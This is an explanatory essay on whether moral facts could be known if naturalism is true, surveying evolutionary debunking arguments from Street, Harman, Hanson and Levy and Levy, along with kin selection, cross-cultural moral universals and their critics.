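# How Could Moral Facts Be Known in a Universe Without a Designer?

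## The question and the terms it needs

Moral epistemology is the branch of philosophy that asks whether and how people know that some acts are right and others wrong. Many atheists believe both that cruelty is wrong whatever anyone thinks of it and that natural selection and culture formed the human mind, with no designer overseeing the result. Some philosophers argue that the second belief makes it hard to see how anyone could know the first to be true.

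In *God and moral knowledge*, the philosophers Crummett and Swenson use a stopped clock to explain the difficulty. Someone who doesn't know the time sees a clock on a wall. If she thinks it has stopped, she should not trust it. It might happen to show the right time, but if she trusted it she would be right only by luck, and nobody would say that she knew the time. Suppose instead that she checks her watch and it agrees with the clock. The clock might still have stopped at the right position, and she might have to conclude that it did if she found it had no battery. Without such a discovery, the better explanation of the match is that the clock is running and that someone set it correctly.

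The comparison is imperfect because a person can check a clock against a watch, while any test of whether moral beliefs are accurate has to take some moral belief as its standard. Crummett and Swenson accept this, and they do not fault atheists for failing to prove, from outside morality, that their moral beliefs are reliable. They argue that people who think nature is all there is have a positive reason to expect those beliefs to be unreliable, just as someone who sees that a clock's battery is missing has a reason to distrust the clock.

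The problem consists of three claims that sit badly together:

1. Some moral claims are true, and true whatever any person or group believes, feels or wants.
2. Human beings know many of these truths.
3. Nothing that shaped human minds aimed at their knowing them.

The three claims are strictly consistent, since even a stopped clock can be right. They conflict only given a further premise, roughly that a belief whose source has no suitable connection with the truth can be correct only by luck, and that such luck rules out knowledge. Anyone who accepts this premise and agrees that it covers moral beliefs has to give up one of the three claims. Sceptics give up the second, and philosophers who tie morality to human attitudes give up the first. Theists, who hold that a perfectly good, powerful and knowing being made the natural world on purpose, can reject the third. An atheist who wants to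 keep all three has to show that the premise is false or that it doesn't apply to moral beliefs.

The word "aimed" in the third claim covers more than a designer's intentions. Natural selection has no goals, but it can favour accuracy when accuracy helps an animal survive. An animal that sees the edge of a cliff where it really is will tend to outlive one that sees it a yard further off. The third claim is therefore that there was no designer and that neither selection nor culture favoured moral beliefs for being true.

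The second claim has strong support in ordinary thought. Crummett and Swenson say that we know, for example, that slavery is wrong and that hurting people for fun is bad. They argue that we should abandon what seems obvious to nearly every reasonable person only if we have a good reason, because all beliefs about the world rest at some point on trusting how things seem. They add that well-known atheists rely on moral knowledge too. Richard Dawkins, for example, criticises the God of the Old Testament as unjust, which he could not justifiably do if he had no idea what injustice was.

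### Moral realism and its two main forms

*Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true independently of anyone's attitudes towards them. *A View on the Possibility of an Ethics Without God* (Crozat, 2025) borrows a test for this independence from the philosopher Michael Huemer, who defines a feature as subjective if having it consists, at least partly, in the attitudes or responses that observers have or would have. Rudeness is subjective by this definition, because manners consist in what people accept as good manners. A loud belch after dinner is rude in the United States but might be a compliment elsewhere. Moral realists hold that slavery, by contrast, was wrong even in societies where almost everyone approved of it.

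Realists can accept that morality depends partly on minds. They can agree, for example, that torture is wrong largely because of what the victim feels, but they deny that its wrongness depends on anyone's opinion of torture. Some writers use "realism" more loosely, for any view on which there are moral facts at all. The puzzle about knowledge arises for the stricter sense, because if moral facts simply reflected human attitudes, people could discover them by discovering their own attitudes.

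Realists disagree about what sort of fact a moral fact is. *Ethical naturalists* hold that moral facts are natural facts. Suppose that being wrong is the same thing as causing needless suffering. The wrongness of beating a dog would then be a fact about the dog's pain and the lack of any good reason for it, part of the world that biologists and psychologists study. In the newsletter essay *Most Philosophers Believe in Objective Morality*, Carini places Sam Harris near this position because Harris takes moral facts to be facts about the well-being of conscious creatures.

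*Non-naturalist realists* hold that moral facts are not natural facts and cause nothing. They often compare moral facts with mathematical ones. Seventeen is prime whatever anyone thinks, although nobody has encountered the number or measured its effects. Similarly, a non-naturalist would say that a complete physical and psychological description of a beating could leave out the fact that it was wrong. The question of how moral facts could be known is hardest for this group to answer, because on their view moral facts cannot help to cause anyone's belief in them. A natural fact might do so, as when a dog's pain causes a bystander to believe that the dog is suffering.

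A person has a *moral intuition* when a moral claim seems true to her, or she believes it, without inferring it from anything else. For example, killing an innocent person strikes most people as wrong when they consider it. People can also reason from their intuitions to further moral beliefs. Crummett and Swenson describe a person who at first sees nothing wrong with factory farming. It seems obvious to her that causing suffering without a good enough reason is wrong, and that cheaper meat is not a good enough reason for tremendous suffering. She changes her mind about factory farming when she learns how much suffering it causes to produce cheaper meat. Two premises of her argument are intuitions, so any general doubt about intuitions would also apply to her conclusion.

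A *defeater* is a reason that removes the justification a belief would otherwise have. Suppose someone believes it is ten past four because a clock shows that time, then finds that the clock has no battery. This discovery removes their reason for the belief without showing that the belief is false, so if they have no other evidence, they should stop believing it. Philosophers who argue from the origins of morality hope to supply a defeater of this kind, so they do not need to show that any particular moral belief is false.

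### Atheism, naturalism and non-natural moral facts

An atheist believes that there is no God. *Naturalism* is the larger claim that nothing concrete exists beyond the natural world and that nature has no built-in purpose. Besides gods, a naturalist rejects ghosts, immaterial souls and cosmic justice, all of which an atheist may accept. For example, someone who believes in a cycle of rebirth governed by karma, but in no creator, is an atheist but not a naturalist. So is someone who thinks the universe tends towards the good without anyone directing it. *Understanding Unbelief* (Bullivant, Farias and colleagues, 2019) found considerable diversity among atheists and agnostics, both within and between the six countries surveyed, which is a reason not to treat unbelievers as a single school.

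The difference matters because Crummett and Swenson direct their argument at naturalism, and allow that there may be plausible rivals to both naturalism and theism. An atheist who believes in some purposive order in nature can reject the third claim, just as a theist does. The difficulty is mostly for atheists who are also naturalists, and most of the literature concerns them.

Despite the names, a naturalist can accept non-naturalism about morality on the definition given above, which concerns only concrete things. Moral truths and numbers are not concrete, because they have no location and cause nothing, so a naturalist can believe in both without accepting anything supernatural. Crummett and Swenson describe naturalism roughly as the view that only the natural world exists, which on a strict reading might exclude non-natural moral facts and perhaps numbers too. An atheist who doesn't call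 herself a naturalist has even less to reconcile, since denying that there is a God leaves open whether there are abstract truths.

Carini reports that Peter Singer, an atheist best known for his work on animals and global poverty, spent much of his career as an anti-realist but now calls himself a non-naturalist objectivist and compares moral truths with mathematical ones. This view is consistent with his atheism, but it leaves open how he or anyone else could find out what the non-natural moral facts are.

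Many professional philosophers are both atheists and moral realists. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, collected the views of 1,785 English-speaking philosophers from around the world. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 62% of the 1,719 who answered the question on meta-ethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and 26% towards anti-realism. Of the 1,770 who answered the question on God, 67% accepted or leaned towards atheism and 19% towards theism. That makes about 1,067 realists and 1,185 atheists. The two groups add up to 467 more than the number of respondents, so at least 467 people, roughly a quarter of the sample, must be both.

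The true overlap is probably larger. Carini reports that 59% of atheist philosophers are realists, which would be about 700 people, but that percentage is second-hand and deserves less weight than the survey's own totals. Of the 1,024 philosophers who answered a more detailed question, 32% accepted or leaned towards naturalist realism and 27% accepted or leaned towards non-naturalism, so neither kind of realism is a fringe view. The sample is limited because fewer than a quarter of the philosophers whom the organisers approached completed the survey, and the number of philosophers who hold a view doesn't show that it is true.

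### Whether moral facts exist and how anyone knows them

Popular debate about God and morality is usually about whether moral facts could exist without God. C. S. Lewis began *Mere Christianity* (1952), probably the best-selling work of Christian apologetics of the twentieth century, with a moral argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Arguments for the Existence of God* gives the usual form of these arguments: there are objective moral facts, God best explains why they exist, and so God probably exists. The same entry lists arguments from moral knowledge under a separate heading.

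Whether moral facts exist is a separate question from whether we can know them. Julius Caesar had an exact number of hairs on his head when he died, but nobody will ever know it. Moral facts might likewise exist without God and still be unknowable to us. Even if moral duties consist in God's commands, God might have kept those commands secret.

Crozat's defence of ethics without God is an argument about the existence of moral facts. Crozat assumes that moral realism is true and observes that, for all anyone knows, there is no God. It follows that, for all anyone knows, there are moral facts and no God. The reasoning is sound as far as it goes, and an atheist can welcome it. But Crozat only assumes that there are moral facts, and does not explain in this argument how a person would tell which moral claims are true.

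Critics of naturalism who argue from moral knowledge can therefore concede, for the sake of argument, that moral facts would exist if naturalism were true. They can also concede that naturalists have moral knowledge, which atheists often suspect them of denying. Crummett and Swenson write, "Obviously they do." Their case doesn't depend on atheists behaving worse than believers. They ask whether any of us, believers included, would have moral knowledge if naturalism were true. In their view, naturalists rely on a moral sense that works while holding a theory on which its working would be an accident. Pointing out that atheists know right from wrong therefore doesn't answer Crummett and Swenson, who start from that fact and argue that theism explains it better.

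### A morality of paperclips

An artificial example shows why its working would be an accident. Suppose the only moral truth were that the right act is always whichever leads to the most paperclips in the universe. Suppose also that one group of early humans somehow grasped this truth and devoted themselves to it, while another believed, falsely in this case, that they ought to feed their children and be loyal to their neighbours. The second group would leave more descendants, and its beliefs would spread. Generations later, its members would find it obvious that parents should care for their children and absurd that anyone should care about paperclips.

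Beliefs about cliffs and predators usually help because they are true. Believing that there is a leopard in the tree, for example, saves a life when there is one. In the imagined case, the helpful moral beliefs are useful because of what they lead people to do, and they would be just as useful whether or not they were true. The philosopher Sharon Street bases a well-known dilemma for realists on this difference.

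A realist may object that morality could not have been about paperclips. If basic moral truths are like those of arithmetic, they could not have been different, and it is pointless to ask what people would have believed if they had been. This objection has some force against anyone who claims that morality might really have been about paperclips, but it does less to remove the worry about luck. If a child draws a card at random and reads on it that seven times eight is fifty-six, her belief could not have been false. She still does not know her multiplication tables if the card is all she has to go on.

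The example shows only that the moral code that is useful to believe may not be the true one. It does not show that the two differed in human history. It also makes a difference more likely by describing a morality in which the survival of people and their children has no value. If survival is good, then beliefs that promoted it may often have been true.

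## What evolution explains about moral beliefs

The paperclip story assumes that evolution shaped people's beliefs about right and wrong. Whether it did is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how much evolution is supposed to explain. A modest claim is that natural selection gave humans a capacity for moral judgement, whatever they go on to judge. A stronger claim is that selection also inclined them towards particular moral views, such as that they should care for their own children. The strongest claim is that selection explains the moral beliefs people now hold, such as that slavery is wrong. Someone could accept the first claim but doubt the second, or accept both and still think that these inclinations explain little of what people believe today.

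In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) argues that selection acted directly on what she calls basic evaluative tendencies, which are wordless pulls towards some responses rather than others. A bird that feels drawn to feed its chicks has a simple tendency of this kind. Once our ancestors could speak and reflect, these tendencies influenced their judgements. Street doubts that anyone inherits a complete judgement such as "one ought to help those who help you", and she accepts that culture and reflection can lead people far from their tendencies. She also warns that the details of her evolutionary claims are speculative.

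### How selection can favour helping others

An animal that gives food away has less for itself, so one might expect selection to weed out helpers. *Kin selection* is one reason why it often does not. A gene that makes an animal help its relatives can spread because the relatives are likely to carry copies of the same gene. The biologist W. D. Hamilton stated the condition exactly in the 1960s. Selection favours helping when

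*rB* > *C*

where *C* is the cost to the helper and *B* the benefit to the recipient, both counted in expected offspring, and *r* is how closely the two are related. Suppose that some act of help costs 1 and brings a benefit of 3. Full siblings have a relatedness of 1/2, so *rB* is 1.5, which is more than the cost, and selection favours the help. First cousins have a relatedness of 1/8, so *rB* is only 0.375 and selection does not favour it. The benefit to a cousin would have to be greater than 8.

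The rule can also predict conflict within families. A mother is equally related to each of her children, so selection favours mothers who give food to whichever child will gain most from it. Each child is twice as closely related to itself as to a full sibling, so selection favours children who take more than their mother would give. Levy and Levy, in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*, use such conflicts to show that kin selection does not straightforwardly predict a belief that family members' interests matter.

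*Reciprocal altruism* can explain help between unrelated animals. If two animals each help the other once, at the same cost and benefit as before, both end up 2 better off. An animal that accepts help and gives none does better still, so helping pays only if it makes later help more likely. At these values, it must raise the chance of a return by more than one third. Tit-for-tat, a strategy of cooperating at first and then copying the partner's last move, does well in mathematical models.

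Darwin also appealed to selection between groups. He thought a tribe with many brave, loyal and sympathetic members would defeat most other tribes. Hale, in *Charles Darwin, sexual selection and the evolution of other-regarding ethics*, presents this argument as part of Darwin's answer to Alfred Russel Wallace. Wallace had denied in 1869 that natural selection could account for the noblest parts of human morality.

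The difficulty with group selection is that a coward in a brave tribe benefits from its victories without sharing the risk. For example, one tribe might have 80 helpers and 20 shirkers, and another 20 helpers and 80 shirkers. In the first tribe each helper has three children and each shirker four; in the second each helper has one and each shirker two. The helpers' share falls in both tribes, from 80% to 75% and from 20% to 11%. Yet their share of the whole population rises from 50% to 52%, because the tribe with more helpers grows faster. Shirkers will eventually take over each tribe unless new groups keep forming in which helpers are concentrated.

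All these models explain behaviour, and Levy and Levy object that behaviour is not the same as belief. Biologists call an act altruistic if it benefits another individual and disadvantages the one performing it, whatever the motive. Their standard examples, according to an essay in The New Atlantis, are ants, bees and wasps, which are not thought to be trying to do the right thing. The models also mostly cover exchanges between two similar individuals, while human morality deals with large groups, social rank and claims of ownership. Street intends her basic tendencies to connect behaviour to belief, but she only sketches how they do so.

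### Hive bees and wolves

In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin argued that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect came close to ours, but he did not expect that conscience to match ours. He thought animals might have a sense of right and wrong that led them to different conduct, just as many have some sense of beauty but admire widely different things. As an extreme case, he imagined people who grew up under exactly the conditions of hive bees. Unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. Darwin thought such a creature would still have some feeling of right and wrong, because it would feel conflicting impulses and later be dissatisfied, or even miserable, if it had followed the less enduring impulse.

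Darwin described the bees' hatred of their nearest relations as "of service to the community". Hamilton's rule, which he did not have, helps explain the killing. Male bees, or drones, hatch from unfertilised eggs and have no father, so a worker has a relatedness of 3/4 to a sister who shares her father but only 1/4 to a brother. Selection favours feeding a brother instead of such a sister only if the food does him three times as much good. The gap is narrower in real hives because a queen mates with many males. If ten of them father equal numbers of workers, the average relatedness between workers is 0.3. The low relatedness probably matters less than the small benefit of feeding a drone, who eats the winter stores and does almost nothing for the colony once the mating season is over. A queen's relatedness to her daughter is 1/2, but a hive usually has room for only one queen, so a fertile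 daughter is also a rival.

Some of Darwin's contemporaries were not persuaded. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick remarked that a superior bee would look for a milder solution to the problem of population. Darwin answered that many human societies had limited their populations by killing infant girls. Frances Power Cobbe feared that virtue would not survive if people generally accepted his theory, and Darwin hoped that few people's confidence in virtue was so fragile.

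The philosopher Mark Linville gives a gentler example in *The Moral Poverty of Evolutionary Naturalism*, an essay for Moral Apologetics, of a low-ranking wolf that feels compelled to give way to its pack leader. If the wolf had a human intellect, it would presumably conclude that it had a duty to give way and that the leader's interests counted for more than its own. Wild packs are mostly parents with their offspring, so the strict hierarchy fits captive wolves better, but Linville's argument requires only some species whose members defer by instinct. His example is also closer to human life than Darwin's, since many societies have taught that the interests of kings and nobles count for more than those of commoners.

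Street adds the example of lions, whose males often kill cubs that are not their own, and argues that if our basic tendencies had been like theirs, our considered judgements would have been different too. That seems likely. It is much less clear how easily our ancestors could have evolved such tendencies, because the bees' habits depend on an unusual system of inheritance and on colonies with a single queen, both of which primates lack. And as Sidgwick pointed out, we don't know how far intelligent bees would revise their morality if they thought about it for long enough.

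The cases also leave open whether the bees' moral beliefs would be false. A realist might say that killing brothers would be right for creatures who lived as bees do. Moral Apologetics' *Mark Linville's Argument from Evolutionary Naturalism, Part IV* allows that a non-naturalist can instead hold that features such as cruelty are necessarily wrong, whatever any species evolves to think, in which case the bees would be mistaken.

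### A capacity for moral judgement

The philosopher Richard Joyce argues that selection produced a specifically moral sense because it helps people resist the immediate benefits of cheating when cooperation would serve them better in the long run. A hunter who merely thinks it wise to share his meat may give in to hunger, while one who feels that he *must* share it is more likely to do so. Levy and Levy reply that people need the same protection against temptation when they store food for the winter or build a shelter. By Joyce's reasoning, selection might equally have produced a general ability to act on reasons, with morality as one of its uses.

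Joyce also drew on the psychologist Elliot Turiel's research, which found that American children distinguished moral rules, such as the rule against hitting, from conventions that a teacher could change by the age of about three. Later studies suggested that this distinction is less universal. Richard Shweder reported in 1985 that Indians treated rules about food and clothing as moral, while Americans treated them as conventional. Kelly and colleagues (2007) found that people's judgements of even whipping and slavery could depend on whether an authority had allowed these practices. In some studies, children did not draw the distinction until their late teens. These results are strong evidence against a fixed, inborn boundary between morality and convention. They are weaker evidence against an inborn capacity for moral judgement, because people who disagree about which rules are moral are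 all making moral judgements.

A capacity can be universal even if selection didn't favour it for its own sake. Nearly every healthy child can learn to read, yet writing is only about five thousand years old, too recent for selection to have built a faculty for it. The biologist Francisco Ayala gives a similar account of morality in *The Difference of Being Human* (2010). He argues that our ancestors could make moral judgements once they could foresee the consequences of their actions, judge which were better or worse, and choose between actions. Selection favoured these abilities for other reasons, such as their use in making tools, and the capacity for ethics came with them. He thinks moral codes themselves come from culture.

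Brain scans fit this account fairly well, since researchers have not found a region that is active in all moral judgements and in nothing else. The evidence is weak, though, because selection could have put several existing systems to a new use.

If Ayala is right, moral thinking might be as reliable as reasoning in general. But intelligence alone doesn't determine what people care about. Darwin's imaginary bees were as intelligent as we are and cared about different things. Linville borrows the philosopher Mary Midgley's description of instincts as "programs with a gap". A crane inherits the urge to fly south but works out some of the route for itself. Humans have much more to work out by reasoning, but Linville thinks they still reason from ends that they got from natural selection.

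### Leanings towards some contents

Street supports her claim about leanings with a list of common judgements. People tend to think, for example, that they have reason to do what would help them survive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should repay good treatment with good. She then reverses each judgement and observes that no known society holds, as basic values, that people should harm those who have been kind and seek out those who have been cruel. Chimpanzees also seem to feel drawn to help others who have groomed them or shared food with them, which suggests that such leanings are older than language.

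Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019), in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, predicted that people everywhere would approve of seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods and respecting prior possession. They found 962 moral judgements of these behaviours in anthropologists' records of 60 societies, and 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people admired open theft as a display of dominance. Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024), in *Moral Universals*, extended the search to 196 more societies by having software count words associated with each behaviour. They found most of the seven in most societies and in every region, although counting words is a cruder way to judge what people approve of than reading the records.

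This is good evidence that the themes are widespread, but it doesn't show that they are innate. Curry and colleagues themselves describe morality as a collection of biological and cultural solutions to problems of cooperation. As the philosopher Daniel Dennett observed, hunters everywhere throw their spears sharp end first, and we don't need a gene to explain that. Intelligent people who live together might likewise keep discovering that returning favours is useful. The themes are also broad enough that a society can prize loyalty to the group and admire raids on its neighbours. ENPA's *Seven Moral Rules Found All Around the World* reports the researchers' impression that societies ranked the seven values differently.

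Societies differ in their particular moral rules. Almost every society forbids some harm and some incest, but Levy and Levy point out that societies disagree widely about whom one may harm and which relatives the incest ban covers. Experiments on sharing show a similar pattern. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses the offer, neither gets anything. When Henrich and colleagues (2005) ran the game in 15 small-scale societies, the average offer ranged from about a quarter of the sum in one society to nearly three fifths in another.

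Infants could help separate inheritance from learning because they have had little time to learn. Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom (2007) showed babies of six and ten months a wooden figure struggling to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down. The babies could then reach for either character, and 26 of 28 chose the helper. Many people took this as a sign of an inborn moral sense.

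Lucca and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment in 37 laboratories and analysed the choices of 567 infants. Only 49% chose the helper, about what chance would produce. In a comparison condition, where the characters pushed a lifeless object, 56% chose the one that pushed upwards, which was not reliably different from chance either. These infants watched the scenes on a screen, whereas the original babies saw a live show, and this may have affected the results. Even so, the much larger study deserves more weight, and for now the experiment gives little support to inborn moral leanings. The case for them rests mainly on the moral themes shared across cultures, the similarities with other animals and the obvious advantage of caring for one's children.

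### The beliefs people hold now

Levy and Levy's most effective argument against a mainly biological account is that moral beliefs change far too fast for genetic evolution to explain. Attitudes to slavery, the position of women and gay people have changed greatly within a few centuries, and in some cases within decades. Many people now believe they should avoid meat or protect distant generations, though neither belief has an obvious reproductive advantage. Some beliefs that would have an advantage are rare, such as the belief that contraception is wrong or that a man may kill his stepchildren. Levy and Levy report that most scientists and philosophers who work on the subject regard culture as the main influence on the content of moral norms.

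Evolved tendencies may still influence moral beliefs as they change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* suggests that an evolved tendency to favour kin may partly explain the belief in special duties to family, even where culture has done much to shape that belief. Reformers can also appeal to this tendency on behalf of strangers. The medallion that Josiah Wedgwood produced for British abolitionists in 1787 bore the words "Am I Not a Man and a Brother?" But the tendency can support either side of the argument over slavery, so it does not explain why the abolitionists won.

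The strongest of the three claims is therefore the hardest to believe. Cuneo (2018), in *The Evolutionary Challenge to Knowing Moral Reasons*, argues that the puzzle about moral knowledge is a problem for non-naturalists only if evolution influenced moral judgement very deeply, which they can reasonably deny. He adds that they would still need to explain what connects their judgements with the moral facts.

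### Whether selection explains any one person's beliefs

Hanson (2017), in *The Real Problem with Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, raises a different doubt by arguing that "natural selection explains our moral beliefs" has two meanings. She illustrates them with an example from the philosopher Elliott Sober, in which every child in a classroom can read at third-grade level because the school admits only children who can. The admission rule explains why the room contains only good readers, but not how Katie, one of those children, learned to read.

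Hanson thinks natural selection works like the admission rule. People who believed that parents should look after their children left more descendants than people who believed the opposite, which explains why the world contains many people with that belief. It does not explain how any particular person came to believe it. Joyce had compared the evolutionary story to discovering that someone once slipped you a pill that made you believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. But a pill acts on one person's mind, whereas selection changes which people exist.

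The same goes for the bees. If killing brothers had helped our ancestors to reproduce, the world would contain creatures who approved of it, but they would be different creatures, so it doesn't follow that you or I would have approved. According to Hanson, the evolutionary story doesn't rule out that the disposition that spread was a real ability to recognise moral facts. She also thinks that if a belief's usefulness is unrelated to its truth, learning that it is useful shouldn't lower our confidence in it, just as learning that a hidden card is a heart doesn't change the probability that it is an ace.

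Some philosophers of biology hold that selection can explain an individual's traits. Karen Neander argues that a person has opposable thumbs because her parents had them, and that a full account of the inheritance must mention the selection that built up the trait over many generations. Hanson replies that selection would still explain the trait through its effect on how common the trait is, so the comparison with the pill would still fail. In *Quantification, Predication, and Epistemic Defeat*, an undergraduate thesis replying to Hanson, Arjomand (2026) argues that selection is part of what causes each individual to hold some moral beliefs and not others, and that this threatens those beliefs' standing as knowledge.

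Hanson's distinction weakens arguments that begin "if we had evolved like bees, we would have believed...", but it does not remove the whole difficulty. If people's inherited leanings help produce their moral beliefs, those leanings are part of their own history, and they can ask whether the leanings have anything to do with moral truth. Hanson would say that this is the old question of how anyone grasps non-natural facts, and that evolution adds nothing to it. She accepts that realists may be unable to answer that question.

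### If culture did most of the work

Levy and Levy think a cultural account could ease the problem for realists, because people do not copy beliefs at random but can prefer teachings that are consistent and well supported. Social learning has also produced impressive knowledge in mathematics, science and technology. Levy and Levy cite Michael Huemer's suggestion that people who are good at learning the truth tend to gain influence and so can spread what they have learned.

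Success in engineering doesn't show that culture favours true moral beliefs over useful ones. Bridges fall down when a society has false beliefs about how to build them, but a society with false beliefs about slavery may grow rich on slave labour, conquer its neighbours and teach their children to think the same. People who rise to influence may also be good at strategy and spread the morality that suits them.

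In one respect culture makes things worse for the realist, because Hanson's objection does not apply to it. Upbringing acts on individuals, much as Joyce's pill does. A baby adopted and raised in a distant country is still the same person, but she may grow up with quite different views about honour, obedience or the treatment of animals. Culture also gives the realist some hope, however, because unlike genetic inheritance it includes argument, criticism and the testimony of people whom the existing rules have hurt.

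## Why selection for survival may not be selection for moral truth

Even if people's moral leanings come partly from natural selection and partly from culture, their moral beliefs could still be reliable. Eyesight also comes from natural selection, and people rightly trust it. An evolutionary argument against moral knowledge therefore needs a reason to treat moral beliefs differently from beliefs based on sight. The usual reason is that moral truths seem to play no part in explaining why anyone believes them.

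### Harman's proton and the burning cat

The philosopher Gilbert Harman raised this difficulty without mentioning evolution. In *Ethics and observation* (1977), he compared two snap judgements. A physicist looks into a cloud chamber, a box of vapour in which charged particles leave visible trails, and thinks, "There goes a proton." Someone else rounds a corner, sees children pour petrol over a cat and set it alight, and thinks that they are doing something wrong. Neither person reasons her way to the judgement, but both need background beliefs to make it.

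For Harman, the two cases differ in what we must assume to explain why each person had her thought. In the physicist's case, it is reasonable to assume that a proton crossed the chamber and caused the trail she saw. If her training alone explained the thought equally well, the thought would not be evidence of a proton. In the bystander's case, we need to assume that the children really are burning a cat and that her moral sense condemns cruelty, but we don't seem to need to assume that burning the cat is wrong. Harman also considers children who burn the cat *because* it is wrong, so that the wrongness might seem to cause what she sees. He replies that their belief that it is wrong would explain their behaviour, whether or not the belief was true.

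If the same holds for all our moral beliefs, there is an *explanatory disconnect*, meaning that a full explanation of them need not mention any moral truth. Non-naturalists might answer that numbers have no observable effects either. But physicists use mathematics to explain what they observe, so their observations indirectly support it, and Harman thinks nobody ever needs a purely moral assumption to explain an observation.

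The philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon disagrees. According to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2022* (2022), he holds that moral facts do explain things. One test is to ask whether the bystander would have made her judgement if it had been false. If the children had been doing nothing wrong, they would presumably have been doing something different, such as stroking the cat, and she would not have condemned them. Harman could insist that we imagine the same burning without its wrongness, in which case she would still have condemned them. According to the teaching website PEPED's *Summary* of his argument, Sturgeon replies that the physicist does no better on such a test. If her theory were badly mistaken and trails of that sort were not signs of protons, she would still have thought she saw a proton.

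This reply works well for someone who thinks the wrongness consists in natural facts such as the cat's pain, because those facts helped to cause the judgement. It helps a non-naturalist much less, because on that view only the pain, and not the wrongness, helped to cause the judgement.

### Tigers and duties

Harman's explanation stops at the bystander's moral sense. Evolution may help explain where she got it, but is moral truth part of that explanation? The belief that there is a tiger nearby and the belief that one has a duty to care for one's children both probably helped our ancestors to leave descendants.

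To explain why believing that a tiger caused a rustle helped animals survive, we have to mention tigers. The belief can help even if it is usually false. Suppose one rustle in twenty comes from a tiger, running away uses 1 unit of energy, and staying put when there is a tiger does harm equal to 100 units. An animal that stays then loses 5 units on average and one that runs loses only 1, so selection favours animals that run at every rustle, although nineteen times in twenty there is no tiger. Running at every rustle helps only because tigers sometimes cause the rustling. On an island that had never had tigers or anything like them, it would waste energy.

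Parents who believed they had a duty to their children fed and protected them, and more of those children survived. As in the paperclip story, the belief spread because of what it led people to do. We can explain its spread in terms of children, food and danger, without referring to the duty itself.

Whether selection favors knowing a truth depends on what an animal can do with it. Street points out that most animals would gain nothing from detecting electromagnetic waves of the lowest frequencies, and would have to spend energy on the organ needed to detect them.

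### Street's dilemma

Street turned this difference into an argument against realism about all values, including non-moral ones such as the value of one's own survival. The argument has seven steps:

1. Natural selection has greatly influenced what people value.
2. If realism is true, some things are valuable whatever anyone's attitudes towards them.
3. Either selection's influence had some relation to these independent truths or it had none.
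4. If it had none, most of our value judgements are probably mistaken, unless we have been extraordinarily lucky.
5. If it had some relation, the only kind that would help the realist is that selection favoured our ancestors for grasping these truths.
6. This is a scientific hypothesis, and a better one is available.
7. So if realism is true, most of our value judgements are probably mistaken.

Street finds this result far-fetched and gives up realism to avoid it. The evidence already discussed bears on the first step, which is easier to accept for broad leanings than for particular moral beliefs. The fifth step is also open to dispute, since third-factor explanations propose another kind of relation, in which one thing accounts for both our moral beliefs and their truth.

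She illustrates the fourth step with a sailor who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides decide her course. Since the wind and tides have nothing to do with where the sailor wants to go, she could reach Bermuda only by chance.

A realist might say that people can reflect on their values and correct them. Street agrees that reflection has changed human values a great deal. But people have to rely on some value judgements to assess others, so if selection distorted all of their starting judgements, their reflection is distorted too.

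One weakness of the Bermuda image is that a drifting boat will almost certainly miss a tiny island in a vast ocean, but might not miss a continent. Likewise, a process that answered a hundred moral questions at random would get about fifty right if they were yes-or-no questions, but about ten if each had ten possible answers. Street assumes that the range of possible values is huge and includes, for example, the view that a thing's being purple is a reason to scream at it. Most people would dismiss that view at once, but they would be using their own values to do so. It is safer to conclude that the sailor has no reason to think she has reached Bermuda than that she has probably missed it, though even the safer conclusion is a problem for someone who hopes to have moral knowledge.

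### The adaptive link account

The realist's other choice is the *tracking account*, which says that selection favoured our ancestors because they could grasp independent truths about value. Street quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit's suggestion that evolution may have selected humans for their ability to respond to reasons, much as it selected cheetahs for speed. On this account, people came to believe they have a duty to their children because there is such a duty and recognising it helped our ancestors survive and reproduce.

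Street's alternative is the *adaptive link account*. A reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface and a Venus flytrap that snaps shut on an insect both link a circumstance to a useful response. Street thinks value judgements do the same job in a more sophisticated way, and people can think a judgement over and reject it. For example, the judgement that we should help those who have helped us links receiving help to giving it. That link tended to benefit our ancestors whether or not the judgement was true.

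Street considers this account simpler because it doesn't mention independent truths about value. She also finds it clearer. A fire can burn an animal and a predator can eat it, but a non-natural moral truth can't physically affect it, so supporters of the tracking account have to explain how grasping such a truth would have helped anyone survive.

The adaptive link account also explains more than the tracking account. People everywhere tend to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, which makes sense if this tendency directed help towards relatives and people likely to return it. A supporter of the tracking account would apparently have to say that outsiders really do matter less, which many people now reject. The tracking account also explains little about why people lack certain values. Hardly anyone thinks plants matter more than human beings. It is easy to see how someone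 who did might leave fewer children, and the tracking account adds only that the view is false.

Ayala proposes that moral judgement arose as a by-product of general intelligence. Humans can also do astrophysics, though nobody thinks selection favoured our ancestors for it. Street replies that this proposal still leaves a choice between tracking and luck, because the same question arises about the underlying ability. If that ability had nothing to do with moral truth, it would be as surprising for it to be good at finding moral truths as for an eye to arise by accident. If it did have something to do with moral truth, the realist still has to explain how our ancestors acquired it.

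The comparison with the eye assumes that moral knowledge needs a specialised faculty. If ordinary reasoning is enough, moral knowledge would be much less of an accident. *Tracking the Moral Truth* allows for this possibility by distinguishing what selection tracks from what individuals can track. Selection may not track moral truth, yet it may have produced individuals who can.

### Whether tracking can be defended

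In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga attacks the sixth step of the dilemma. He thinks Street cannot appeal to simplicity because she has granted realism for the sake of argument, so both accounts already include moral facts. This reply seems weak, because the dispute is about whether moral facts belong in this particular explanation, and they could exist without belonging in it.

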